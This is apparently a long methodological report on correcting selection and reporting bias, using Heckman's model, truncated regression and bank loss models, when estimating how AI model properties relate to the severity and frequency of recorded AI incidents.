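Case II can make a correlation larger or smaller, but it can't reverse or remove it. This is a serious limit because selection can create a correlation between two unrelated quantities.

Suppose two quantities, $x$ and $y$, vary independently and each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). If we keep only the cases in which $x + y$ exceeds 1, about 24% of the total, the correlation between $x$ and $y$ in those cases is about −0.62, because a case with a low $x$ is kept only if its $y$ is high, and vice versa.

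The figure comes from comparing the variances of the two quantities' sum and difference, which are both 2 before selection. Selection on the sum reduces its variance to 0.47 but does not change the variance of the difference. Because the two quantities have the same spread, their correlation after selection is $(0.47-2)/(0.47+2)$, or −0.62. The Case II formula would move this estimate further from the true value of zero, to −0.71, because selection has reduced the standard deviation of $x$ to 0.79.

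Statisticians call this *Berkson's effect*, or collider bias. *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) described it for hospital patients. A patient who doesn't have diabetes must be in hospital for some other reason, such as an inflamed gallbladder. Gallbladder disease therefore looks rarer among diabetic patients than among other patients, even if diabetes has no effect on it.

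The same thing happens if the press reports only harms that are severe or involve a famous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems cause 1,000 harms, 400 of them involving famous models, and that one in ten is severe whether or not the model is famous. The press reports all 400 harms from famous models, including 40 severe ones, but only the 60 severe harms from obscure models. In the database, a tenth of the famous models' harms are severe, compared with all of the obscure models' harms, and the correlation between fame and severity is −0.73. If the famous models are also the more capable ones, an analyst might conclude that capability makes harms less severe.

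*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives a medical example with the same structure. In its simplified account of British testing in early 2020, only front-line health workers and people ill enough for hospital could get a test. Health workers would then seem to have milder illness than other people who tested positive, even if their jobs exposed them to more of the virus.

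They also discuss a symptom-tracking app whose users were twice as likely to report a COVID-19 infection if they took ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs instead looked mildly protective. The researchers who analysed the app data found that non-random sampling alone could explain the first result.

Berkson's effect can produce a negative correlation, a positive one or none. Griffith and colleagues note that it disappears if the two causes' effects on the chance of selection multiply. Suppose the press reports 5% of minor harms from obscure models, and that fame doubles this chance while severity triples it. The press then reports 10% of minor harms from famous models, 15% of severe harms from obscure ones and 30% of severe harms from famous ones. Severe harms are three times as likely to be reported as minor ones for both kinds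 of model, so no false correlation arises. If fame and severity reinforce each other more strongly than this, the false correlation is positive. An analyst who knows only that both affect reporting therefore can't tell the direction of the bias.

Complete reporting of harms would not remove every bias of this kind. *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death*, which uses cancer and suicide as its example, points out that even a complete set of death certificates contains no information about the living. An apparent link between two causes of death can therefore be too strong or have the wrong sign.

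### Heckman's model

The economist James Heckman developed the best-known remedy in the 1970s. His paper *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977) applied it to women's wages. The aim is to estimate how much each year of schooling adds to the hourly wage that employers would offer a woman. The survey data are a censored sample because they include schooling and number of children for every woman, but wages only for women who have jobs.

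The *outcome equation* describes the wage that a woman could earn, whether or not she works:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is years of schooling and $\beta_1$ is the amount each year adds. The error $\varepsilon$ stands for everything else that affects the wage, such as talent or drive, and has standard deviation $\sigma$.

The *selection equation* describes whether she works:

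$$s = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x + \gamma_2 c + \eta$$

If $s$ is above zero, she works and the survey records her wage. Here $c$ is her number of young children, and the error $\eta$ covers unmeasured influences on her decision to work. By convention, $\eta$ has a standard deviation of 1 because $s$ has no natural unit.

Heckman assumes that the two errors are jointly normal with correlation $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, an ordinary regression on the working women gives the right slope. If drive makes a woman both more likely to work and better paid, $\tau$ is positive and the slope is usually wrong.

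Write $g$ for the part of $s$ that the survey can predict, $\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 x + \gamma_2 c$. The chance that a woman works is then $\Phi(g)$, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $g$. Across all women, $\eta$ averages zero. Among those who work, its average is

$$M(g) = \frac{\phi(g)}{\Phi(g)}$$

where $\phi(g)$ is the height of the bell curve at $g$. This quantity is the *inverse Mills ratio*. It is small when nearly everyone with the same characteristics works and large when hardly anyone does: 0.20 if 90% of them work, 0.80 if half do, and 1.75 if 10% do. A woman who works when few women like her do so probably has an unusually high $\eta$.

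Because $\varepsilon$ tends to rise with $\eta$, the average wage among working women is

$$E(y \mid x, c, \text{working}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \tau\sigma M(g)$$

An ordinary regression leaves out the last term. Heckman saw that selection bias is therefore an example of the familiar problem of a missing explanatory variable, and that an analyst can calculate that variable and add it to the regression.

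### Why the extra term removes the bias

Suppose employers would offer an average of \$15 an hour to women with 10 years of schooling and \$27 to women with 16 years, so each year adds \$2. Let $\tau\sigma$ be \$3. Among women with two young children, 10% of those with 10 years of schooling work, as do 90% of those with 16 years.

Few of the less educated women work, and those who do earn an average wage of $15 + 3 \times 1.75$, or about \$20.30. The more educated women who work earn an average of $27 + 3 \times 0.20$, or about \$27.60. A regression that ignores selection would estimate that a year of schooling adds about \$1.22 to the wage instead of \$2, because it compares an unusually driven minority with a fairly ordinary majority. Subtracting \$3 times $M$ from each average recovers the \$15 and the \$27.

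The economist doesn't know the \$3 in advance, but can work it out by comparing women with the same schooling but different numbers of children. At 13 years of schooling, suppose half of the women with two young children work and 90% of the women with none do. Their values of $M$ are 0.80 and 0.20. Among the women who work, those with two young children earn about \$1.80 more on average. If children have no effect on the wages employers offer, only selection can explain that difference. Dividing it by the difference in $M$, 0.60, gives \$3.

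Heckman's *two-step estimator* does this for the whole sample at once. The first step is a probit regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes-or-no outcome depends on measured characteristics, assuming normally distributed errors. The analyst fits it to all the women, whether or not they work, and calculates $M$ for each one. The second step is an ordinary regression of wages on schooling and $M$ among the women who work. The coefficient on $M$ estimates $\tau\sigma$, and a value near zero suggests that selection caused little bias, if the rest of the model is right.

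The alternative is *maximum likelihood*, which estimates both equations together by finding the values that make the whole dataset most probable. With $e = (y - \beta_0 - \beta_1 x)/\sigma$, the quantity to maximise is

$$L = \prod_{\text{not working}} \left[1-\Phi(g)\right] \times \prod_{\text{working}} \frac{\phi(e)}{\sigma}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{g+\tau e}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}}\right)$$

Each woman without a job contributes a factor to the first product, although nobody knows what she would have earned.

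When Heckman applied the method to American women aged 30 to 44, he found that selection substantially biased the estimates of how much women worked, but he found little evidence that it biased the estimates of hourly wages.

### What identifies the model

Economists say that data *identify* a quantity if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value uniquely. For identification, Heckman's model needs the characteristics of the unselected cases, because without them the first step can't estimate anyone's chance of selection. It also needs a reason to attribute a pattern in the wages to selection rather than to schooling.

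In the wage example, that reason was the assumption that young children affect whether a woman works but not what employers would pay her. This is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some variable affects whether a case is selected but has no effect of its own on the outcome. The data can show that children affect employment, but not that they have no effect on wage offers. Mothers may lose experience during career breaks, or some employers may discriminate against them. If so, part of the \$1.80 isn't due to selection and the correction is wrong.

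The model can produce an estimate without an exclusion restriction. If schooling is the only variable in both equations, $M$ is a nonlinear function of schooling alone, while the model assumes that schooling affects wages linearly. The estimator then attributes any curvature in the relationship between schooling and wages to selection.

$M$ is nearly a straight line over most of its range. If $g$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the chance of selection runs from 16% to 84%, the correlation between $g$ and $M$ is above 0.99 in absolute value. Adding $M$ to the regression makes the standard error of the schooling effect roughly ten times larger, and the economist would need about a hundred times as many women to regain the lost precision. The shape of $M$ also comes entirely from the assumption that $\eta$ is normally distributed. If $\eta$ were spread evenly over a fixed range instead,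 the correction term would be an exact straight line, and no amount of data could separate it from the effect of schooling.

Some recent work tries to do without exclusion restrictions. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) warns that both of Heckman's estimators can perform poorly when no variable is excluded, and proposes a class of models that relax the assumptions of normal errors and a linear selection equation. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) also drops the normality assumption, and relies instead on a condition on the shape of the selection equation, which it argues most real selection processes meet. Both methods still need information about the unselected cases, because they estimate how selection depends on measured characteristics.

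### How the estimators perform

Researchers often use the correction without an exclusion restriction. Wolfolds and Siegel (2019), in *Misaccounting for endogeneity*, found that only 54 of 165 papers using Heckman's method in leading journals of business strategy and organisation theory claimed to have a valid restriction.

Criminologists have applied the method no better. They use it because courts set prison terms only for the people they send to prison, so the terms other offenders might have received are missing. In *Is the Magic Still There?*, Bushway, Johnson and Slocum (2007) reviewed 25 articles in the journal *Criminology* and found four with a potentially valid exclusion restriction. Only three clearly used the inverse Mills ratio, and many of the others seem to have substituted a predicted probability. In two of the articles, the correction term had a correlation of 0.9 or more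 with the severity of the crime. The researchers could fit their model only by leaving crime severity out of the equation for sentence length, even though severity would be expected to affect sentence length.

*Foul or Fair?* (Puhani, 1997) surveyed simulation studies, in which researchers generate data with a known answer and check which method recovers it. Maximum likelihood did best when $M$ was not too closely correlated with the other variables, and the two-step method gave reasonable results. When the correlation was high, an uncorrected ordinary regression on the selected cases was the most robust of the simple methods. That regression is biased, but the corrected estimates can vary so much from sample to sample that any one of them is likely to be further from the truth than the regression's estimate.

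*On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem* (Yamagata and Orme, 2005) also found, in simulations where $M$ was highly correlated with the other variables, that non-normal errors could make maximum likelihood falsely indicate severe selection bias. The two-step method depends less on normality, according to Bushway and colleagues, but they consider it a mixed blessing that it nearly always produces an estimate. Maximum likelihood sometimes fails to produce one when there is no exclusion restriction, which at least alerts the analyst.

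Researchers also often run a regression with and without the correction and, if the results agree, conclude that selection doesn't matter. Bushway and colleagues point out that this assumes the correction was valid.

### Applying the model to incidents

Heckman's model seems to suit the severity correlation. Severity corresponds to the wage, the model property to schooling, and reporting to having a job. Heckman's model also allows reporting to depend on unmeasured causes of severity, which Case II does not.

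But the first step requires a row for each unreported harm, giving at least the AI model involved, and an incident database contains only reported harms. A probit regression on those records would push the estimated chance of reporting towards 100% for every harm. $M$ would then be zero everywhere, and the second step would be an ordinary regression. Maximum likelihood has the same problem, because the first product in the formula has no terms and the second is largest when every chance of selection is 1. If the software didn't stop with an error, it would return the uncorrected result. Some estimators for truncated samples don't need the missing rows, but they require stronger assumptions.

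An analyst could try to fill in some of the missing rows from another database. Incidents that appear in AIM but not in the AIID have descriptions and are known to be missing from the AIID, so the model's first step could be estimated. The result would describe only how the AIID differs from the combined collection, because harms that never reached the news are missing from both.

The analyst could also study chatbots rather than individual harms. A list of 80 chatbots includes those with no recorded incidents, so the analyst can estimate how the chance of having at least one record depends on a chatbot's characteristics. The outcome might be the average severity of each chatbot's harms, which is missing for chatbots without records. This is a censored sample of chatbots, and Heckman's model could correct for the missing averages, but not for errors in the averages of the other chatbots.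 If the press reported only the worst tenth of a chatbot's harms, the average severity of its records would be far too high, and the second step would use that average uncorrected.

Severity data also fit the model's assumptions badly. Most harms are probably minor and a few are catastrophic, so the errors are unlikely to follow a bell curve, and Yamagata and Orme's simulations show how maximum likelihood results could then be misleading. Analysts might simplify severity to a yes-or-no variable, such as whether anyone died, but Bushway and colleagues note that the two-step method has no simple equivalent for such outcomes. A related model with two probit equations exists, but in one of the studies they reviewed it failed to reach a solution because it lacked an exclusion restriction.

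The developer's log described earlier would suit the method much better, because it has a row for every conversation, checked or not. Suppose reviewers tend to check conversations that look troubling, for reasons the log doesn't record, and give each one they check a severity score. The number of reviewers on duty would affect the chance of a check without affecting what the chatbot said, so it could serve as the excluded variable.

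### Candidates for an exclusion restriction

Even if someone compiled a list of unreported harms, the analyst would need a variable that affects reporting but has no direct effect on severity. Competing news is probably the most promising candidate. A harm that occurs during a war or a sensational trial is less likely to be covered than the same harm in a quiet week.

Eisensee and Strömberg used this idea in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007) to study how television coverage affects American aid. In May 1999, a storm reportedly killed 278 people in India, but the American television networks didn't cover it because they were covering a school shooting that happened near Atlanta the same day. They did cover a similar storm in India about a year earlier, when there was less other news.

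They tested the pattern on 5,212 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002, of which the networks covered about 10%. They measured competing news by the time that evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories. An extra 2.4 minutes (two standard deviations) lowered a disaster's chance of coverage by 4 percentage points, and the Olympic Games lowered it by about 5 points. Neither measure was significantly related to the number of people killed or affected, as one would hope, since the timing of natural disasters doesn't depend on what else is in the news.

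The study was possible because a research centre in Belgium keeps a register of disasters that includes those American television did not cover. AI harms have no such register, and they are harder to date than earthquakes. A chatbot may damage someone's health over several months, and the press may not report it until a lawyer files suit. Contributors to incident databases can also find an old article long after a busy news week, which would weaken the effect of competing news on what the database contains.

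Some events that fill the news also affect AI harm directly. An election, for example, gives people a reason to fake videos of politicians. Eisensee and Strömberg rejected elections as a measure of competing news because they affect politics directly, and an analyst of AI incidents would have to reject them too. Sporting events seem safer, although they also attract ticket scams.

The victims' language or country has a much larger effect on reporting. Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a disaster in Africa must kill 40 times as many people as a similar one in Eastern Europe to have the same chance of American coverage. But language and country are poor exclusion restrictions because they can also affect the harm. A chatbot trained mostly on English text may give worse medical advice in Amharic, and a person who follows bad advice may fare worse where hospitals are scarce. The analyst would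 then mistake a real difference in severity for an effect of selection.

The effect of severity on coverage may also depend on language. Garg and Fetzer (2025) found that coverage of disasters abroad is strongly related to the number of deaths, especially when the victims have close social ties to the reporting country. A selection equation that included language and severity only as separate terms would miss any such interaction.

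A developer's fame fails for a similar reason. Famous developers attract more reporters, but they also tend to have more capable models and different users, so fame is related to the property under study and possibly to the harm. Reporting laws make disclosure more likely, but they may also lead companies to take more care to prevent serious accidents.

The habits of the AIID's few prolific contributors might be a better source. If one of them went on holiday for a month, fewer reports would get in, without affecting how badly anyone was hurt. The drop would shrink if the contributor caught up afterwards. A burst of activity would work less well than an absence, because contributors often search harder in response to the harms themselves, as Atherton did in Kosovo.

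Researchers can also create an exclusion restriction deliberately. *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes that credible ones are hard to find in existing data, and cites a study of Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment, in which researchers randomly varied how intensively they followed up with participants. People assigned more follow-up were more likely to respond. A body that investigates AI complaints could do the same by randomly choosing some cases for extra effort.

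Even without data on unreported harms, a good excluded variable can help detect selection. Heckman notes that variables with no effect on the outcome may seem to affect it in a selected sample. If recorded AI harms are more severe on average in weeks with heavy competing news, and the news does not affect severity, then severity must influence what gets into the database.

Correcting for selection requires knowing the reporting probability as well as the sign of the selection. Suppose that just as many harms occur in busy weeks as in quiet ones, but 20% fewer are recorded, and the recorded harms are on average 0.1 points more severe on some scale. The database would look the same whether the reporting probability had fallen from 50% to 40% or from 5% to 4%. Under Heckman's assumptions, however, the records from quiet weeks would overstate average severity by about 0.5 points in the first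 case and about 2.3 points in the second.

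## What if nothing at all is known about the unreported harms?

Heckman's model needs rows for unreported harms. Other estimators use only the recorded harms and replace the missing rows with an assumption about how severity is distributed.

The bias that a correction has to remove can be large. Suppose a model property $x$ and the severity of harm both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.50, but the press reports only the worst tenth of harms. Among the reported harms, the correlation is about 0.23. The slope of severity on $x$ shrinks even more, from 0.50 to 0.11, if both variables are measured in standard deviations across all harms.

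For example, harms from models with an average $x$ have an average severity of 0, while harms from models two standard deviations higher have an average severity of 1. The press reports 7% of the first group's harms and 37% of the second's. Because every reported harm had to pass the same severity threshold, the reported averages are 1.66 and 1.88, a difference of 0.22 instead of the true difference of 1.

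An analyst can ignore selection if it doesn't depend on anything unobserved. Truncated samples generally violate this condition, according to *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer on regression with truncated data.

### Truncated regression

If the analyst knows the threshold, *truncated regression* can recover the original slope. Call the threshold $t$, and let $e = (y - \beta_0 - \beta_1 x)/\sigma$ as before. The quantity to maximise is

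$$L = \prod_i \frac{\phi(e_i)/\sigma}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{t-\beta_0-\beta_1 x_i}{\sigma}\right)}$$

The numerator is the likelihood from an ordinary regression. The denominator is the chance that a harm with that value of $x$ would be severe enough to pass the threshold. Dividing by it accounts for the exclusion of milder harms from the database.

The method works because a bell curve falls off faster the further you go into its tail. In the example, reported harms exceed the threshold by an average of 0.38 for models with an average $x$ and 0.60 for models with a high $x$. The first group's reported harms fall off faster, so the centre of its curve must lie further below the threshold.

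Stata's *understanding truncation and censoring* (2016) simulated heights with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 3.5, then discarded everything below 64. The remaining heights should average about 67.2. From these, truncated regression estimated the original mean as 64.98 and the standard deviation as 3.51, almost exactly the simulated values.

That cut removed about 39% of the cases. Removing 90% makes the estimate much less precise, because the centre of the curve is then far from any data. If the analyst has to estimate both the average and the spread of severity from the worst tenth of harms, they need about 250 times as many records to match the precision of a random sample.

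The method also needs the right threshold. A UCLA tutorial uses data on 178 students in a programme that requires an achievement score of at least 40. It warns that entering 39 as the threshold would change the results slightly, even though no student scored exactly 40. EViews' *Truncated Regression Models*, the manual for another statistics package, explains that the likelihood isn't defined unless the threshold is known.

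News coverage has no such threshold. The AI Incident Database includes the bus collision in Toyooka, although nobody was hurt, while many worse harms are missing from it.

### When the selecting variable is unobserved

*Correcting for Truncation Bias Caused by a Latent Truncation Variable* (Bloom and Killingsworth, 1984) addresses this harder case. Its model has the same two equations as Heckman's, one for the outcome and one for selection, but the analyst has no data on unselected cases and knows only that the selecting variable was above zero for every case in the sample.

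They derived a maximum likelihood procedure for estimating the model. With jointly normal errors, and in the notation used earlier for Heckman's model, the likelihood is

$$L = \prod_i \frac{\dfrac{\phi(e_i)}{\sigma}\,\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{g_i+\tau e_i}{\sqrt{1-\tau^2}}\right)}{\Phi(g_i)}$$

The numerator is the term each working woman contributed to Heckman's likelihood. This likelihood omits Heckman's product over the women without jobs and instead divides each record's term by $\Phi(g_i)$, the record's estimated chance of being in the sample.

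The formula shows how little information about reporting the records contain. If the two errors are uncorrelated ($\tau = 0$), the second term in the numerator equals the denominator and they cancel. The chance of being reported then disappears from the likelihood, so the records can't be used to estimate it. If the errors are correlated, selection affects only the shape of the recorded data: it skews the severities and can curve their relation to $x$. The estimator can attribute these patterns to selection only because it assumes that severity was symmetrically distributed and linearly related to $x$ before selection.

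Suppose that every harm has a 50% chance of being reported ($g = 0$) and that $\tau$ is 0.8. The records then follow a *skew-normal* distribution, with likelihood $2\phi(e)\Phi(4e/3)/\sigma$. The same formula describes a database that contains every harm, if severity itself is skew-normal. Half of the harms are missing in the first case, and the true average severity differs between the two cases by $0.64\sigma$. More records couldn't help an analyst choose between them. If the records were more lopsided for some values of $x$ than for others, the same ambiguity could affect the estimated slope.

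The same problem arises with distributions other than bell curves. For any reporting rule that gives every harm some chance of being recorded, dividing the number of records at each severity by that chance gives a population of harms that would have produced the same database. Researchers can therefore separate severity from reporting only by assuming something about how severity is distributed or how the chance of recording changes with severity.

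Software for the method has problems too. The econometrics program TSP fits both Heckman's model and Bloom and Killingsworth's with the command *SAMPSEL*. Its manual says the likelihood often has several peaks, so the program tries 27 values of the correlation between the errors, from −0.9999 to 0.9999, and starts its search from the best one. The highest peak is often at a correlation of almost exactly 1 or −1, and the manual says it isn't clear how to interpret the model then. The program also doesn't check whether the variables in the selection equation are enough to identify the model.

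Billfeld and Kim (2019), in *Semiparametric correction for endogenous truncation bias with Vox Populi based participation decision*, argue that when the selection rule is completely unobserved, researchers may be unable to tell even the direction of the bias. Their estimator does not assume normally distributed errors, but it needs a separate survey in which experts say whether a typical member of their group would take part. For AI incidents, researchers might ask hospital staff or loan officers whether a certain kind of harm would ever become public. This could be useful, but it would amount to collecting data on the unreported harms.

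### How the method worked for bank losses

Bank regulators have had a very similar problem. In the early 2000s, they wanted banks to hold capital against *operational losses*, which come from fraud, failed systems, lawsuits and outside events such as terrorist attacks. Few banks had kept good records of these losses, and most of the available data covered losses that had become public.

de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues (2003), in *Using Loss Data to Quantify Operational Risk*, used two commercial databases of losses above \$1 million, compiled from news reports, court filings and securities filings. A loss could be missing because the bank never disclosed it, because no newspaper thought it worth an article, or because the database company missed the article. AI harms can go unrecorded for the same reasons.

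In their model, each loss has its own threshold, drawn at random, and becomes public only if it is larger than that threshold. Let $\ell$ be the natural logarithm of a loss in millions of dollars. The chance that a loss becomes public follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$\pi(\ell) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\ell-m)}}$$

Here $m$ is the log size at which half of losses are reported, and $a$ controls how steeply reporting rises with size. They first tried a normal distribution for the thresholds, but the calculation often failed to reach a solution.

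For the losses themselves, they relied on *extreme value theory*, the mathematics of rare large events. It implies that, for a broad class of distributions with many extreme values, the logarithms of amounts above a high enough limit approximately follow an exponential distribution:

$$f(\ell) = \frac{1}{b}e^{-\ell/b}$$

The losses themselves then follow a power law, known as a Pareto distribution. A larger $b$ means that very large losses are more common. The likelihood again divides each record by the chance of seeing it:

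$$L = \prod_i \frac{f(\ell_i)\,\pi(\ell_i)}{\int_{u_i}^{\infty} f(\ell)\,\pi(\ell)\,d\ell}$$

where $u_i$ is the logarithm of the databases' \$1 million entry limit, adjusted for inflation.

Using only American losses, they estimated $b$ at 0.64 in one database and 0.66 in the other. At 0.64, losses ten times as large are about 36 times as rare. In both databases, a loss of \$86 million had a 50% chance of being reported. The chance was about 10% for a loss of \$5 million and 80% for \$500 million.

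In the raw data, one loss in a hundred was above \$300 million, but after correction that threshold fell to about \$20 million.

The databases drew on similar news sources and would share any bias in the news, so their close agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The estimates also depend heavily on the shape of the reporting curve. Well below \$86 million, a logistic curve is almost the same as an exponential one, and multiplying an exponential reporting curve by an exponential distribution of losses gives another exponential. The smaller losses therefore determine only the difference $1/b - a$, about 0.78 in the first database.

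A $b$ of 1.28 with no selection would give the same 0.78. One true loss in a hundred would then be above about \$360 million, instead of \$19 million. These possibilities are distinguishable in the model because a logistic curve flattens as it approaches 100%, which mostly affects the largest losses. But 95% of the reported losses in that database were below about \$88 million. If real reporting rates flattened at another point, or levelled off below 100%, the estimate of $b$ would change.

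### Checking the answer

To check their estimates, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues used them to simulate a million years of losses for banks of different kinds and worked out how much capital each kind would need. A typical large international bank had 50 to 80 losses above \$1 million a year. With a $b$ of 0.65, it would need \$1.3 to \$1.8 billion to cover its losses in 99.9% of years, or \$2.5 to \$3.5 billion to cover them in 99.97%. Some large banks were setting aside \$2 to \$7 billion at the time.

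The figures are the right size, but this is a weak test. For a bank with 60 such losses a year, raising $b$ from 0.55 to 0.75 increases the capital needed to meet the 99.9% standard from \$0.6 billion to \$4 billion, so a fairly wide range of estimates would have looked plausible. Many banks had also set their own figures as a customary share of total capital, without measuring their losses.

A better test became possible when banks began to collect internal records. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan (2007) examined losses above €10,000 at six large banks whose records for 2001 seemed relatively complete. Distributions with many extreme values fitted well, and the results were within a factor of ten of the earlier estimates from public data, which the researchers counted as consistent. They couldn't rule out a *lognormal*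 distribution, in which the logarithms of losses follow a bell curve and extreme losses are rarer than under a power law.

The 2003 study also compared the size of losses across lines of business, which is close to a severity correlation. Reported losses were clearly larger in some lines than in others. In one database, the top 5% of losses started at \$265 million in trading and sales, compared with \$60 million in retail banking. But the method gave no clear answer as to whether the difference came from the losses themselves or from how they were reported.

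To find out which, de Fontnouvelle and colleagues fitted the model in two ways. When they let severity vary between business lines but kept the reporting curve the same, one loss in a hundred exceeded about \$33 million in trading and about \$15 million in retail banking. When they kept severity the same and let the reporting curve vary, a loss had to reach \$187 million in trading to have an even chance of being reported, but only \$68 million in retail banking. They could not reject either version using the data.

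An analyst who compared AI incidents by a property of the model, rather than bank losses by business line, would face the same choice between two explanations. If the recorded harms are more serious for one kind of model, its harms may actually be worse, or journalists may miss more of its minor ones. The bank researchers could not tell which explanation was right, even with losses measured in dollars and a theory about how those losses were distributed.

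### Severity ratings are not dollars

Bank losses are measured in money. The researchers also removed estimated amounts and unsettled lawsuits, so they knew fairly precisely how large each remaining loss was. AI incidents include deaths, wrongful arrests and faked videos, which have no common unit, so researchers usually rate the severity of each incident.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which rates incidents from the AI Incident Database, is a good example. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses its ratings of 1,498 incidents. Each incident has 30 ratings from 0 to 5, which separately cover direct, indirect and inferred harm for each of ten kinds of harm, such as physical, financial and privacy harm. Giudici and colleagues stress that the ratings are *ordinal*, which means that a 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may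 differ in size from the step from 1 to 2.

Even the bottom of the scale is hard to interpret. One aircraft incident is rated 4 for direct physical harm and 1 for malicious content, which suggests that a 1 can mean practically no harm.

An analyst can't tell how quickly severe harms become rarer without knowing how much more harm each rating step represents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1 and ten have a rating of 5, so the number falls by a factor of about 3.3 per step on average. The ratings are equally compatible with each step meaning twice as much harm, which gives a $b$ of about 0.58, a little below the figure for banks, and with each step meaning ten times as much, which gives a $b$ of about 1.9. In a power law with a $b$ above 1, the average harm is infinite.

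An analyst could avoid choosing distances by assuming that the ratings divide an underlying bell curve of severity. But ratings from 1 to 5 provide only four independent proportions for each kind of model. The analyst would have to use these to estimate the centre of the curve, the boundaries between ratings and the chance of reporting at each level. Bloom and Killingsworth's method depends on the shape of the curve, which would be almost impossible to check.

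Extreme value theory, which underlies the bank model, doesn't help with ratings either. It describes how a measured quantity behaves far above a limit, but a scale that stops at 5 puts every catastrophe in the same category.

Ratings may also depend on press coverage. The size of a bank's loss doesn't depend on how many newspapers report it, but someone rating an AI incident knows only what the reports contain. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the AI Incident Database holds 565 reports on 75 self-driving incidents, an average of seven to eight per incident. If an incident has twenty articles, some may describe injuries that emerged weeks later or a lawsuit that lists the victim's losses. A single short article may mention neither, so the same harm could receive a lower rating.

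Fame could then make the model property correlate with rated severity, even if every harm were recorded. The estimators in this section correct only for missing harms and treat the recorded severities as accurate. If coverage inflated the ratings, a regression would attribute that inflation to the model property.

The bank model also assumes that a loss's threshold is unrelated to its size. This is questionable for banks, since a fraud that requires many accomplices may be both larger and harder to hide. It is even less plausible for AI, because a victim's language and country can affect both how much publicity an incident gets and how severe it is.

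### What would justify a severity distribution?

The best evidence would be a complete record of harms in at least one setting, measured in units that don't depend on press coverage, such as money lost, days in hospital or deaths. An analyst could then see the actual distribution and check for a power law by plotting the share of harms above each size against that size, with both on logarithmic scales. A power law gives a straight line, as many of the groups of losses at the six banks did.

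The estimates should also stay about the same when the analyst discards the smaller harms and refits the model. De Fontnouvelle and colleagues did this with the public bank losses, raising the minimum loss size in stages from \$1 million to \$10 million. Their estimates of $b$ stayed between 0.64 and 0.80, with no trend.

Correcting a severity correlation would require checking the distribution of severity separately for models with high and low values of $x$. If severity followed a bell curve for weak models but a lopsided distribution for capable ones, a method that assumed a bell curve for both would wrongly attribute the difference to selective reporting. A distribution that fits one type of harm also might not fit another. For example, a car collision involves a limited number of people, while a faulty medical chatbot could give the same bad advice to thousands.

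Financial losses from AI-enabled fraud are probably the closest match to the bank data, because they have a dollar value and some are very large. With enough confirmed losses, an analyst could try the random-threshold model on them. But extreme value theory would support the results only for losses above a high limit, and most frauds are probably small.

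## Can incident counts separate a more harmful model from a more closely watched one?

People want to know both how severe a model's harms are and how often they occur. The occurrence correlation concerns frequency, and an analyst would estimate it from the number of records for each model. But a model may have many records because it harms many people or because many people are watching it. Algebra shows how far an analyst can tell these two explanations apart.

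### Two slopes and one estimate

Suppose that a model with exposure $E$ and harm rate $h$ causes harms independently of one another. Their number then follows a *Poisson distribution*, the usual model for counts of independent events, with an average of $E \times h$. If each harm has the same chance $\pi$ of entering the database, the number of records $N$ is also Poisson:

$$N \sim \text{Poisson}(E \times h \times \pi)$$

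Statisticians call this *thinning*. The number of unreported harms is also Poisson and is independent of $N$. So if a model's averages stay the same, a month with unusually many records is no more likely than any other to have unusually many unreported harms.

Now let the harm rate and the reporting probability both depend on a model property $x$. Natural logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log h = a + \beta x \qquad\qquad \log \pi = c + \gamma x$$

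The analyst wants $\beta$. If it is −0.3, each extra unit of $x$ multiplies the harm rate by $e^{-0.3}$, or 0.74. The other slope, $\gamma$, describes how reporting changes with $x$. Adding the two equations and the logarithm of exposure gives

$$\log(\text{expected records}) = \log E + (a + c) + (\beta + \gamma)\,x$$

If exposure is known, a regression of the counts on $x$ estimates $\beta + \gamma$. All pairs of slopes with the same sum give the same probability to every possible set of counts, so the data can determine the sum but not $\beta$ or $\gamma$ separately. If the regression omits exposure, and $\log E$ has a slope of $\delta$ on $x$, it estimates $\beta + \gamma + \delta$.

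Take two chatbots with equal use, the second of which scores one unit higher on a safety test. The first causes 1,000 harms and the second 741 ($\beta = -0.3$). However, the second comes from a better-known company, and 3.3% of its harms get reported, compared with 2% of the first one's ($\gamma = 0.5$). The database should then hold 20 records for the first chatbot and about 24 for the second. The safer chatbot looks worse, and other explanations fit those counts equally well:

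| Explanation | Harms from each chatbot | Share reported | Expected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second is safer but more closely watched | 1,000 and 741 | 2% and 3.3% | 20 and 24 |
| The second is more harmful and equally watched | 1,000 and 1,221 | 2% and 2% | 20 and 24 |
| Both are equally harmful, but the second is more closely watched | 1,000 and 1,000 | 2% and 2.4% | 20 and 24 |

Counts of 20 and 24 are too small to show any difference, since more than half the time, two chatbots with identical expected counts would differ by at least 4. With fifty times as many harms, the expected counts would be 1,000 and 1,221, and the analyst could estimate that the combined slope is between about 0.12 and 0.28, but all three explanations would still fit.

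Exposure is the easiest of the three quantities to deal with, because it is often measurable. If the second chatbot also had twice as many users, it would have about 49 records, and a regression without exposure would give a slope of 0.89. Dividing by use would bring the slope back to 0.2, which is still the sum of $\beta$ and $\gamma$.

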